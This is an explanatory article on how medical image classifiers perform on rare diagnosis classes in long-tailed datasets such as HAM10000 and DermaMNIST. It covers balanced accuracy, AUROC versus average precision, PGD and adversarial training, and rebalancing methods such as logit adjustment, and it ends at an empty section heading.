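# Per-class robustness of medical image classifiers trained on long-tailed data

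## Rare diseases, average scores and altered images

A medical image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes an image such as a chest X-ray or a close-up of a mole and assigns it a diagnosis from a fixed list. Its developers train it on images already labelled with a diagnosis, then test it on images they held back. Per-class robustness is how well the classifier recognises each diagnosis, measured separately, when some diagnoses have few training images or when blur, bad lighting or deliberate tampering alters the images.

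Per-class robustness matters because a few common conditions fill most of any hospital's archive, while many uncommon ones share the rest. A dataset with this shape has a long-tailed distribution. Its largest classes are called head classes, its smallest are called tail classes, and the imbalance ratio is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest. In *How Does Pruning Impact Long-Tailed Multi-Label Medical Image Classifiers?*, Holste, Jiang and colleagues (2023) worked with chest X-ray collections in which some findings had fewer than 100 training images and others had more than 70,000. In *Foundation Models Meet Medical Image Interpretation*, Jiao, Hao and colleagues (2026) review large networks that developers pretrain on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. They credit pretraining with easing the shortage of labelled images, but still list the long tail of rare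 diseases among the open problems.

### HAM10000 and DermaMNIST

Much of the work on this subject uses the HAM10000 collection of skin images, which is the running example here. Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler (2018) released it in *The HAM10000 dataset*. It contains 10,015 photographs of pigmented skin lesions, which doctors took through a dermatoscope (a hand-held magnifier for skin) over a period of 20 years at the Medical University of Vienna and at Rosendahl's skin cancer practice in Queensland, Australia. The photographs fall into seven classes, which cover more than 95% of the pigmented lesions seen at the two sites.

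| Diagnosis | Images | Share of dataset | One fifth of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanocytic nevus (ordinary mole) | 6,705 | 66.9% | 1,341 |
| Melanoma | 1,113 | 11.1% | 223 |
| Benign keratosis | 1,099 | 11.0% | 220 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 514 | 5.1% | 103 |
| Actinic keratosis and Bowen's disease | 327 | 3.3% | 65 |
| Vascular lesion | 142 | 1.4% | 28 |
| Dermatofibroma | 115 | 1.1% | 23 |

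The class sizes in the table only partly reflect how common these conditions are. A follow-up programme in Vienna for patients at high risk of melanoma, who tend to have many moles, supplied 3,954 of the images, 3,720 of them nevi. Dermatologists do not usually monitor dermatofibromas or vascular lesions, so the series contains few of them. Without this series, nevi drop to about 49% of the images and the imbalance ratio falls from 58 to about 35. The Australian images are biased in a different way, because Tschandl and colleagues took only lesions with a matching pathology report from that practice. They ended up with 803 nevi and three vascular lesions. Dermatofibroma, the smallest class, is a harmless and fairly common growth, so a tail class is a class with few images and not necessarily a rare disease. HAM10000's tail classes can stand in for rare diseases in an experiment, but the dataset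 does not include the really rare skin conditions.

Most robustness experiments use a miniature version called DermaMNIST. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2021) created it by shrinking the images from 600×450 pixels to 28×28. It is one of 18 small datasets in *MedMNIST v2*, a collection for comparing algorithms with little computation. They warn that the collection is not for clinical use, since so much shrinking can remove the signs of disease. DermaMNIST has 7,007 images for training, 1,003 for validation (choosing settings during development) and 2,005 for testing.

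*TAET* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a paper on defending long-tailed classifiers against attack, gives DermaMNIST's imbalance ratio as 58.66. The full dataset has 6,705 nevi and 115 dermatofibromas, a ratio of 58.3. The paper's figure probably comes from the training set alone, since seven tenths of each class is about 4,693 nevi and 80 dermatofibromas, and 4,693 / 80 is 58.66. With that split, a model's score on dermatofibromas would be based on about 23 test images.

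The 10,015 images show only 7,470 distinct lesions, because Tschandl and colleagues kept shots of the same lesion at different angles and magnifications as a natural way to give a network more variety. This is harmless within a training set, but if one picture of a mole is in the training set and another is in the test set, the model gets credit for a lesion it has already seen. *MedMNIST v2* generally split data by patient. However, Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh (2024), in *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets*, obtained the file lists and found 1,006 lesions, about 13% of the total, in more than one part of DermaMNIST. Of these, 641 had pictures in both the training and test sets.

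They published two repaired versions. DermaMNIST-C moves every picture of a shared lesion into the training set, which leaves 8,215 images for training, 573 for validation and 1,227 for testing. DermaMNIST-E trains on all 10,015 images and uses separate images from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration's (ISIC) 2018 contest, 193 for validation and 1,511 for testing. The first repair makes the test set smaller, which is a particular problem for the tail classes because they had the fewest images to begin with. If the number of dermatofibromas shrank in proportion, about 14 remain in the test set.

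### Accuracy and balanced accuracy

Accuracy is the share of all test images that the model labels correctly. Per-class recall is the same share within one class. If $TP_c$ is the number of class $c$ images that the model gets right and $FN_c$ the number it gets wrong, then

$$\text{recall}_c = \frac{TP_c}{TP_c + FN_c}.$$

Balanced accuracy is the plain average of the recalls over all $C$ classes:

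$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \text{recall}_c.$$

Ordinary accuracy is also an average of per-class recalls, but it weights each class by its number of test images. With HAM10000's class proportions, nevi get 67% of the weight and dermatofibromas get 1.1%, whereas balanced accuracy gives each of the seven classes 14.3%.

A classifier that ignores the image and always predicts "nevus" has 100% recall on nevi and zero on every other class, including melanoma. Its accuracy is about 67%, but its balanced accuracy is 1/7, or 14.3%, which is also the average result of picking one of the seven labels at random.

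The weighting also distorts comparisons between real models. Suppose a new training method raises dermatofibroma recall from zero to 100% but makes the model misclassify another 1.7% of the nevi. Accuracy stays about the same, because the model gets 115 more dermatofibroma images right and about 115 more nevus images wrong, while balanced accuracy rises by 14 percentage points.

Yang and colleagues nonetheless chose accuracy as one of their two standard measures, reasoning that there is "no severe class imbalance" in their datasets. This is hard to defend for DermaMNIST. Their ResNet-18 baseline, a standard image network of modest size, reached 73.5% accuracy, less than seven points above the constant answer. That number alone doesn't show whether the network had learned anything about the rare classes. *A comprehensive study of skin lesion segmentation and classification using deep learning*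 cautions that overall accuracy may mislead on HAM10000 and lists balanced accuracy among the measures to use.

Balanced accuracy has its own problems. It is noisy because tail classes have so few test images. With 23 dermatofibromas, one changed answer moves that class's recall by more than four points and balanced accuracy by 0.6. The score also doesn't depend on which wrong label the model gives, so calling a melanoma a harmless mole lowers it as much as calling the melanoma a carcinoma, though only the carcinoma label is likely to lead to prompt treatment. Because balanced accuracy is an average, it can also hide failure on one class. A model with 85% recall on six classes and zero on the seventh still scores 73%.

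### AUROC and average precision

Accuracy and recall require one answer from the model, but many medical tasks call for several. A chest X-ray can show more than one finding, so the classifier gives each finding a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as positive. Sensitivity, which is recall for the finding, is the share of images with the finding that the model flags. Specificity is the share of images without the finding that the model does not flag. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity.

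Researchers often want a measure that does not depend on the threshold, and they usually choose AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate, which is one minus specificity, as the threshold moves from strict to lax. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen image with the finding scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking.

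For a rare finding, a high AUROC can go together with a nearly useless alarm. Take 10,000 X-rays and a finding present in 0.5% of them, with a model that has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Fifty images show the finding, and the model flags 45. Of the other 9,950, it wrongly flags 10%, or 995. Precision, the share of positive calls that are right, is therefore

$$\frac{45}{45 + 995} \approx 4.3\%.$$

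About 22 in 23 alarms would be false. Yet an ROC curve drawn in straight lines through this operating point has an area (AUROC) of 0.90, which most readers would consider good. For half the alarms to be genuine at the same sensitivity, specificity would have to rise to about 99.5%. That change would make a useless alarm usable, but it would raise the AUROC only to about 0.95.

This happens because the false-positive rate divides the number of false alarms by the number of healthy images, so when there are very many healthy images, the rate can stay small despite many false alarms. Precision divides the number of correct alarms by the total number of alarms, so each false alarm lowers it.

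Average precision uses precision in place of the false-positive rate. As the threshold falls, the model finds more of the true cases, and at each step one can record its precision. With $P_k$ and $R_k$ for precision and recall at the $k$-th threshold,

$$AP = \sum_k (R_k - R_{k-1})\,P_k,$$

which is the area under the precision-recall curve. Mean average precision, or mAP, averages this over all findings. Random scores earn an average precision roughly equal to the finding's prevalence, so about 0.005 in the example above, where AUROC would show 0.5.

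Holste and colleagues made average precision their main measure because AUROC "can become heavily inflated in the presence of class imbalance". This wording is a little loose, because AUROC depends only on how the model ranks sick images against healthy ones, and stays the same whether the finding is common or rare. Yang and colleagues consider this an advantage. However, how useful a given AUROC is to a doctor does depend on how rare the finding is.

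Average precision has the opposite drawback because it depends on prevalence. The same model scores higher on a test set where the finding is more common, so values for a common and a rare disease are not directly comparable. Holste and colleagues avoided this problem by tracking the relative change for each disease. The people who build a test set also often choose its mix of cases. The ISIC Archive describes one of its 2018 contest test sets as a modified "real world" setting with more benign lesions than malignant ones. A precision figure from such a set may not hold in a clinic with a different mix of patients.

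Averaging over findings can also hide losses on the rare ones when a model is compressed. Holste and colleagues compressed chest X-ray classifiers by pruning, which means setting the smallest of a network's internal weights to zero. Mean average precision did not drop significantly until they had removed 60 to 65% of the weights, but rare findings tended to lose a fifth of their average precision at lighter pruning than common ones did. The rank correlation between a finding's frequency and the share of weights removed when it reached that loss was 0.61 on one dataset and 0.93 on the other.

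### Three meanings of "robust"

Papers in this field use the word "robust" for at least three properties, and evidence for one of them says little about the others.

A classifier can be robust to class imbalance, meaning that its recall on tail classes holds up even though it saw few examples of them in training. Balanced accuracy and per-class recall measure this on clean, unaltered images.

Another is robustness to image faults and to changes of setting. A corruption is a realistic fault, such as blur or sensor noise, that nobody chose to fool the model. *MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024) is a benchmark made by adding such faults to clean test images at five levels of severity. For DermaMNIST, the faults include several kinds of noise and blur, compression artefacts, pixelation, and brightness and contrast that are too high or too low. They also include two faults specific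 to dermatoscopy: black corners from the instrument's round field of view, and characters that the camera prints over the picture. Each level has a fixed setting. For example, "too bright" might mean multiplying brightness by 1.1 at the mildest level and by 1.9 at the most severe.

Simulation is needed here partly because HAM10000 is unusually clean. Tschandl and colleagues removed images that were out of focus or had gel bubbles over the lesion, and corrected the exposure and colour of others. A model that does well on their images has therefore been trained on few poor-quality ones.

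Moving a model to another hospital changes the patients as well as the picture quality. Di Salvo and colleagues name imaging machines, post-processing, acquisition protocols and patients as causes of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. Filters can imitate a dim lamp or a shaky hand but not a different patient population, so testing for that requires images from somewhere else. One dataset in the MedMNIST collection, PathMNIST, contains bowel tissue slides and takes its test images from a different clinical centre than its training images.

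The remaining sense is robustness to deliberate attack. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, within a fixed small limit, so that the model misclassifies it. Corruptions such as noise arise independently of the model, whereas an attacker searches for the change that most increases the model's error on a given image.

### Attacks and adversarial training

The limit on an attack is the perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$. In the most common version no colour value of any pixel may move by more than $\epsilon$, so that an attack on the image $x$ must stay inside the set

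$$\mathcal{B}(x) = \{x' : \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon\}.$$

Wang and colleagues use a budget of 8/255. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may shift any value by up to eight steps, about 3% of the range. Each shift is small, but the attacker may shift all 28 × 28 × 3 = 2,352 values in a DermaMNIST image at once. Some papers limit the total size of the change instead. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues, 2020) suggests a budget of 4 by that measure for an image of 50,000 pixels, which is not comparable with 8/255 because the two budgets measure different things.

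The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It relies on the loss, $\mathcal{L}$, a number that is large when the model gives the true label $y$ a low probability. Training a network means adjusting its weights to bring the loss down. PGD leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to push the loss up:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \text{Proj}_{\mathcal{B}(x)}\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_{x^{(t)}} \mathcal{L}(f(x^{(t)}), y)\big)\Big).$$

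At each step, the gradient $\nabla$ shows whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss. The sign function keeps only this direction, so every value changes by the same small amount $\alpha$. The projection then moves any value outside the budget back within it. The attack usually starts from a random point near the original image and repeats the step a set number of times. Wang and colleagues test their models with 20 and with 100 steps of 1/255 each. Computing the gradient requires the model's internal weights, so PGD represents an attacker with full access.

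Robust accuracy is accuracy on the images after such an attack, and it is only as trustworthy as the attack. If PGD fails on an image, a cleverer search might still succeed, so robust accuracy under PGD can overstate the model's real resistance. For this reason many papers add AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020. It runs an ensemble of different attacks, none of which needs tuning by hand, and an image counts as safe only if every one of them fails. For all five training methods that Wang and colleagues compared on DermaMNIST, scores were lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. (Those scores were balanced robustness, the average of the per-class recalls after an attack.)

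The main defence is adversarial training: the developer attacks the model throughout training and teaches it to label the attacked images correctly. Formally, the developer looks for weights $\theta$ that solve a min-max problem,

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S} \; \max_{x' \in \mathcal{B}(x)} \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x'), y),$$

where $S$ is the training set. The inner maximum asks for the worst permitted version of each image. Nobody can compute it exactly for a neural network, so PGD supplies an approximation. The outer minimum is ordinary training on those worst versions. As the weights change, old attacks lose their force, and the developer has to generate new ones for every batch of images. This is expensive. With the ten attack steps that Wang and colleagues use in training, each update of the weights takes roughly eleven times the gradient computation of normal training.

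The sum in that formula runs over images, and two thirds of HAM10000's images are nevi. Other things being equal, adversarial training will therefore mainly make nevi harder to attack, and a class with 80 images will have little effect on the average. For years researchers mostly avoided this problem. Margeloiu and colleagues noted in 2020 that adversarial training studies do not typically use highly imbalanced datasets. They then discarded four of HAM10000's seven classes and trained on 800 images from each of the remaining three.

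## The view that rebalanced training is the remedy

Research on long-tail learning assumes that a classifier fails on rare classes mainly because of how its developers trained it. Ordinary training lowers the average loss over all images. DermaMNIST has about 4,693 training images of nevi and 80 of dermatofibromas, so a classifier can lower its loss by leaning towards "nevus" when an image is ambiguous. It may still have learned what a dermatofibroma looks like, in which case developers can recover the lost recall without new images by changing how they sample, weight or score the classes.

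The best evidence for this comes from experiments that retrain only the last layer of a network, which turns the features extracted from an image into a score for each class. Bhattacharya, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *GazeLT*, give results for chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A network with ordinary training recognised 1.7% of the images from tail classes. Retraining the last layer on a balanced mix of classes raised this to 30.0%, and recall on the head classes rose slightly too, from 41.9% to 43.3%. Much of the information about rare findings must already have been in the features. (30% is still poor, so this can't be the whole story.)

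### Resampling and reweighting

Resampling changes how often the network sees each class. Undersampling drops images from the large classes. Cutting every DermaMNIST class to 80 images, the size of the dermatofibroma class, would discard 92% of the training set. Oversampling repeats images from the small classes. To match the nevi, each dermatofibroma image would have to appear about 59 times as often as each nevus image. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *TailBoost* that copies add no new variation, so the network may memorise the 80 images instead of learning to recognise the disease.

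Reweighting keeps the images as they are and multiplies the loss on each one by a class weight. The simplest weight is one over the class size, which again favours a dermatofibroma by 59 to 1. A milder version, class-balanced loss, assumes that each extra image of a class adds less information than the one before. It replaces the class size $n$ with an effective number,

$$E_n = \frac{1-\beta^n}{1-\beta},$$

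and uses $1/E_n$ as the weight. With $\beta = 0.999$, the 4,693 nevi count as about 991 images and the 80 dermatofibromas as about 77, so the ratio of the weights falls from 59 to 13. Focal loss, another common choice, shrinks the loss on images that the network already classifies confidently, whatever their class.

### Balanced softmax and logit adjustment

Resampling and reweighting are rules of thumb, but probability theory gives an exact correction under certain assumptions. A network gives each class $y$ a score $z_y$, which researchers call a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

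$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

After ordinary training, these approximate the probability of each diagnosis in a population with the same mix of classes as the training set. Bayes' rule splits that probability into two parts,

$$p_{\text{train}}(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,\pi_y}{p_{\text{train}}(x)},$$

where $\pi_y$ is the share of training images in class $y$ (the prior) and $p(x \mid y)$ is how likely such an image is among cases of $y$. If all $C$ classes were equally common, $1/C$ would take the place of $\pi_y$. The denominator is the same for every class, as is $1/C$, so

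$$p_{\text{balanced}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p(x \mid y) \;\propto\; \frac{p_{\text{train}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_y}.$$

Taking logarithms gives the corrected score, up to a constant that all classes share:

$$z_y^{\text{balanced}} = z_y - \log \pi_y.$$

Menon and colleagues introduced this rule, logit adjustment, in 2021. *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) gives the same derivation. If the network's probabilities are right, no other rule achieves a higher balanced accuracy.

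Balanced softmax, which Ren and colleagues proposed in 2020, builds the correction into training. It adds the logarithm of each class's size $n_y$ to the score inside the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{z_y + \log n_y}}{\sum_k e^{z_k + \log n_k}} = -\log \frac{n_y e^{z_y}}{\sum_k n_k e^{z_k}}.$$

The added term already accounts for the advantage of common classes, so training does not push the network to build that advantage into $z$. At test time the developer drops the term and uses $z$ alone. This is why the logarithm is added during training and subtracted afterwards. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) treats balanced softmax and the training version of logit adjustment as the same method.

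Suppose an ordinarily trained network is choosing between nevus and dermatofibroma, and the nevus score leads by 3. The odds are $e^3 \approx 20$ to 1 for nevus, so dermatofibroma gets $1/(1+e^3)$, or about 5%. The difference between the two log priors is $\log(4693/80) = 4.07$. Removing it turns the lead of 3 into a deficit of 1.07, and dermatofibroma's probability becomes

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-1.07}} \approx 75\%.$$

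The image alone favoured dermatofibroma by nearly 3 to 1, but the network had combined this evidence with prior odds of 59 to 1 against that diagnosis.

Both numbers are correct, but for different mixes of patients. In a clinic with the training set's mix, about 95% of the lesions with these scores are nevi, and a doctor who wants to be right as often as possible should choose nevus. The 75% for dermatofibroma holds where the two conditions are equally common, which is how balanced accuracy weights them. Logit adjustment is therefore partly a decision about which errors matter. Developers can also make a partial adjustment by subtracting $\tau \log \pi_y$, a form that *Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022* (2022) gives. With $\tau = 0.5$, dermatofibroma gets about 28%.

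During training, the effect resembles reweighting. *Adaptive Logit Adjustment Loss for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* (2021) shows that a tail image produces a larger gradient than a head image with the same score. When the two scores in the example are equal, balanced softmax gives a dermatofibroma image a probability of 1.7% and a nevus image 98.3%. The gradient on the true class's score is the probability minus one, so its size is 0.983 for the dermatofibroma and 0.017 for the nevus, a ratio of 59. The total over the 80 dermatofibroma images therefore equals the total over the 4,693 nevus images. Unlike a fixed weight, this ratio changes as the scores move apart.

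The derivation assumes that $p(x \mid y)$ is the same in training and testing, and that the network has estimated it well. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* argues that scarce data undermines this for tail classes. Eighty photographs are a small sample of what dermatofibromas look like, and removing the prior can't make up for appearances missing from that sample.

The network may also have absorbed a prior that differs from the class counts. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) estimates the learned prior by averaging the model's own predictions, and removing that prior raised accuracy by 0.2 to 1.7 points on two large collections of everyday photographs. Getting the prior badly wrong has a larger effect. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) combined balanced sampling with logit adjustment, which removes the prior again after the sampling has already removed most of it. On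 a long-tailed set of everyday photographs, the combination had lower head accuracy than logit adjustment alone (48.7% vs. 62.4%), higher tail accuracy (31.4% vs. 26.1%), and overall accuracy about two points lower.

### Margins, separate training and synthetic images

Another family of methods trains the network to classify rare classes correctly by a larger margin. Label-distribution-aware margin loss, or LDAM, subtracts a margin $\Delta_y$ from the true class's score during training, so the network must raise that score to reach the same loss. *Long-tailed Visual Recognition via Gaussian Clouded Logit Adjustment* (2023) explains that the margin is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the class size, which gives smaller classes larger margins. The margin for dermatofibroma would be about 2.8 times the margin for nevus. Balanced softmax also puts rare classes at a disadvantage during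 training, and *A Systematic Review on Long-Tailed Learning* (2024) groups margins and logit adjustment in one category because they are sometimes hard to distinguish.

Separate training, or decoupling, is the method behind the NIH result above. Developers first train the whole network on the natural mix of classes, since every image helps it learn useful features. They then freeze those features and retrain the last layer on class-balanced samples. They retrain only this layer because it holds a set of weights for each class, and the weights of head classes tend to grow larger overall, which inflates their scores.

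Synthetic images are meant to add the variety that resampling lacks. MixUp blends two images pixel by pixel and blends their labels in the same proportion, while CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another. Both can ruin a skin image, because the diagnosis may depend on a fuzzy border or a faint network of pigment. Diffusion models avoid this crude blending by generating new images from noise. But Wei and colleagues argue that a generator trained on very few tail images may not capture how varied the disease is, and may produce unrealistic lesions. This seems a serious problem for the whole approach, because synthetic images are hardest to make for the classes that most need them.

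### The 2022 chest X-ray benchmark and MONICA

Early comparisons of rebalancing methods used everyday photographs. A 2022 benchmark by Holste and colleagues, *Long-Tailed Classification of Thorax Diseases on Chest X-Ray*, extended these comparisons to two chest X-ray datasets with 19 and 20 classes. The smallest class had 7 training images and the largest had 53,000. Bhattacharya and colleagues later used the same data and splits. The table gives their recall figures, in percent, on test sets with equal numbers of images per class. Head classes have more than 1,000 training cases and tail classes have fewer than 100. MIMIC is a large public X-ray collection from a Boston hospital.

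| Method | NIH head | NIH medium | NIH tail | MIMIC head | MIMIC medium | MIMIC tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 41.9 | 5.6 | 1.7 | 50.3 | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| Reweighting | 24.8 | 35.9 | 25.8 | 47.3 | 13.9 | 13.3 |
| LDAM margins | 41.0 | 13.3 | 14.2 | 49.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LDAM, reweighting late in training | 41.0 | 36.7 | 30.8 | 44.7 | 25.6 | 31.1 |
| Last layer retrained | 43.3 | 37.4 | 30.0 | 49.0 | 30.6 | 36.7 |
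| GazeLT | 40.4 | 41.1 | 41.7 | 48.0 | 27.8 | 48.9 |

Among the older methods, retraining the last layer had the best average over the three groups on both datasets. Compared with ordinary training, it roughly doubled the average, from 16.4% to 36.9% on NIH and from 18.8% to 38.7% on MIMIC, with almost no loss on the head classes. Margins alone helped little, and on MIMIC they did not improve results for the tail classes.

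In *MONICA*, Ju, Yan and colleagues (2024) ran a much wider comparison, implementing more than 30 methods and testing them on 12 medical datasets, mostly with the same network (ResNet-50) and settings. ISIC-2019-LT, a skin dataset with eight classes, has 100 test images per class. The version in the next table has an imbalance ratio of 100, as does the DermaMNIST training set, which Ju and colleagues resampled. DermaMNIST's only head class is nevus, and its tail is the two smallest classes.

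| Method | ISIC head | ISIC medium | ISIC tail | DermaMNIST nevus | DermaMNIST medium | DermaMNIST tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.0 | 60.7 | 38.3 | 95.8 | 61.9 | 44.1 |
| Resampling | 69.5 | 61.3 | 49.3 | 92.0 | 65.8 | 59.8 |
| Reweighting | 68.0 | 55.3 | 53.7 | 87.3 | 65.3 | 69.2 |
| LDAM margins | 78.5 | 55.7 | 41.7 | 92.6 | 63.7 | 53.2 |
| Balanced softmax | 62.5 | 54.3 | 61.0 | 89.4 | 67.4 | 76.6 |
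| Last layer retrained | 74.5 | 59.7 | 55.7 | 88.5 | 73.4 | 70.1 |
| DisAlign | 81.0 | 60.0 | 52.3 | 85.7 | 66.0 | 75.7 |
| GCL | 57.5 | 63.3 | 71.3 | 68.8 | 73.1 | 90.0 |

DisAlign learns a correction to the scores in a second stage of training. GCL (Gaussian clouded logit) adds random noise to the scores during training, with more noise for tail classes, and then retrains the classifier on resampled data. In MONICA, GCL also uses MixUp, without which its ISIC average dropped from 64.1% to 62.0%. Ju and colleagues conclude that the strongest methods now combine several families of methods.

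Which method scores best depends on how the results are averaged. Ju and colleagues average over the three class groups, which puts balanced softmax first on DermaMNIST with 77.8%, just ahead of GCL with 77.3%. This gives nevus, the only class in its group, as much weight as the four medium classes together. When the seven classes are weighted equally, as in balanced accuracy, GCL stays at 77.3% and balanced softmax drops to 73.1%. Ordinary training gets 61.6%, so both methods clearly improve on it.

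Rebalancing helped more as the imbalance grew. At an imbalance ratio of 500 on ISIC-2019-LT, tail accuracy was 12.7% with ordinary training, 19.7% with resampling, 41.7% with balanced softmax and 46.0% with GCL. But on OrganAMNIST, a set of abdominal CT images, resampling lowered tail accuracy from 68.6% to 63.4%.

Rebalancing is also harder when one image can show several findings. Repeating an X-ray with a rare finding also repeats any common findings in it, which creates a new imbalance. In MONICA, LDAM reached a mean average precision of 25.6% on CheXpert, a large chest X-ray dataset with 14 labels, compared with 42.1% for ordinary training.

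### Results from 2026

GazeLT adds information about where radiologists look. Bhattacharya and colleagues split each eye-tracking recording of a radiologist reading an X-ray into four time windows. They expected the early windows to cover obvious findings and the later ones to cover incidental findings, some of them rare. They trained a teacher network to reproduce these attention patterns, then trained an ordinary ResNet-50 with LDAM while pushing its features towards the teacher's. Once trained, the ResNet-50 needs only the X-ray as input.

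GazeLT's tail recall was 41.7% on NIH and 48.9% on MIMIC, well above that of the retrained last layer. If the test sets had 30 images per class, as the percentages suggest, GazeLT classified 50 of 120 tail images correctly on NIH, against 36 for the retrained last layer, and 44 of 90 on MIMIC, against 33. On the separate MIMIC test set with a natural mix of classes, however, GazeLT's balanced accuracy was 29.2%, slightly below the retrained last layer's 29.6%. Using eight time windows instead of four barely changed GazeLT's average on NIH (40.3% instead of 41.0%), but tail recall fell to 27.5% and head recall rose to 48.6%.

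TailBoost, by Wei and colleagues, makes synthetic tail examples from skin images. It uses a saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that stand out from their surroundings, as a rough guide to where the lesion is. The method pairs a tail image with a head image, divides both into patches and mixes the features of matching patches. The tail image always contributes at least half, and more where the patch is salient, so the mixed example should keep the rare lesion and take mainly background skin from the head image. The mixed example is given the tail label. A further loss pulls features of the same class together and pushes different classes apart, using a learned centre for each class.

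On ISIC 2018, which has the same seven classes as HAM10000, TailBoost raised tail accuracy from 68.1% with ordinary training of the same network to 87.7%, but nevus accuracy fell from 95.7% to 89.1%. Overall accuracy on the balanced test set rose from 77.0% to 84.8%. The synthetic examples were not enough on their own, as accuracy without the class centres was 75.2%. When Wei and colleagues replaced their mixing with a diffusion-based method and kept everything else the same, accuracy was 79.8%.

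The same experiments suggest that imbalance is only part of the problem. With ordinary training, a ResNet-50 reached 51.6%, while the hybrid network used for TailBoost reached 77.0% and raised tail accuracy from 36.2% to 68.1%. On this dataset, the choice of network made a bigger difference than the long-tail method did.

### The cost to common classes

Critics of rebalancing can point to GCL's result on DermaMNIST. Ordinary training mislabelled 56 of the 1,341 nevi in the test set, while GCL mislabelled 419. But GCL correctly classified about two dozen more of the roughly 50 tail images and did better on the medium classes. Some of the 363 extra errors on nevi would presumably lead to needless biopsies.

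The head class isn't always harmless either. In PAD-UFES-20, a Brazilian set of smartphone photographs, the head classes are basal cell carcinoma, a cancer, and actinic keratosis, while melanoma is the tail. Compared with ordinary training of the same network, TailBoost raised melanoma accuracy from 20% to 85% but cut head accuracy from 82.5% to 35.0%. These percentages are consistent with 20 test images per class, which would mean it found 13 more melanomas and missed 19 more head lesions. Wei and colleagues call this a balanced solution, and it did have the best overall accuracy, but a clinic might reasonably reject that trade-off.

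Defenders can reasonably argue that rebalancing helps tail classes without doing much harm to head classes. In Ju and colleagues' results, DisAlign improved the ISIC tail by 14 points and the head by 2, although they call a trade-off between the two inevitable. Retraining the last layer barely lowered performance on the chest X-ray head classes. With logit adjustment, developers can also set $\tau$ after training according to how serious each kind of error is.

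Rebalanced training can improve how a classifier ranks images, beyond any shift in the decision threshold. Li (2026), in *Uncertainty‐suppressed long‐tailed learning with lightweight feature adaptation*, found that class-balanced loss raised average precision on CheXpert's tail findings from 0.214 to 0.270 and lowered it on the head findings from 0.740 to 0.728. A threshold shift cannot explain the tail improvement, because adding a constant to one finding's score leaves the ranking of images, and so the average precision, unchanged. LDAM reached 0.286 on the tail, which conflicts with its collapse on CheXpert in MONICA. Li applied LDAM's margin to each finding separately, and details like this may explain the difference.

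### Wrong labels in rare classes

Reweighting gives every tail label more influence on training, including the wrong ones. If annotators mislabelled 1% of DermaMNIST's training nevi as dermatofibromas, they would add 47 false examples to 80 real ones, making more than a third of the class wrong. Inverse-frequency weighting would amplify every one of those errors. Chest X-ray datasets are especially prone to such errors because software extracts most of their labels from written reports. Lai, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Long-tailed multi-label classification with noisy label of thoracic diseases from chest X-ray*, added 26 rare diseases to one such dataset and had to include a step for correcting suspect labels. The *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026) kept report-derived labels for training but used radiologists' labels for testing.

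Li tested this worry on CheXpert, which marks some labels as uncertain. The proposed loss multiplies each label's weight by 1 if the label is certain and by a smaller factor if it is uncertain. Without reweighting, Li's network had an average precision of 0.239 on tail findings. Ordinary reweighting raised this to 0.298, and reducing the weight of uncertain labels raised it further to 0.331. So uncertain labels limited the benefit of reweighting but didn't cancel it. CheXpert is a fairly mild test, because its rarest label still has 3,523 positive images and an uncertain label is not necessarily wrong.

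Removing suspect labels can be worse than keeping them. In *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) tested ten methods for learning from faulty labels, not including reweighting by class size. In one experiment they corrupted 20% of DermaMNIST's training labels. Co-teaching, which trains two networks and keeps only images with a small loss, discarded every correctly labelled image of two minority classes early in training and ended with zero accuracy on both. The networks had not yet learned those classes, so their correct labels produced larger losses than most of the wrong labels elsewhere.

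Ma and colleagues responded by setting a different selection threshold for each class and adding label smoothing and an extra loss term. These changes raised the accuracy of a method called DISC from 45.2% to 57.2% on a set of retinal photographs with real annotation errors. A developer cleaning a long-tailed dataset therefore has to account for class size at that stage too.

### Unaltered test images

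The benchmarks in this section mostly test unaltered images, usually from the same collections as the training images. The Bayes derivation shows why high tail recall on these benchmarks may not carry over to altered images. Logit adjustment corrects $\pi_y$, but blur or an attack changes $p(x \mid y)$. In the worked example, the image evidence favoured dermatofibroma by nearly 3 to 1. If blur changed those odds to 2 to 1 against, the adjusted network would again predict nevus, even with the prior fully removed. Researchers who defend long-tailed classifiers against attack have therefore used balanced softmax in adversarial training.

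## The view that every class must be defended against attack

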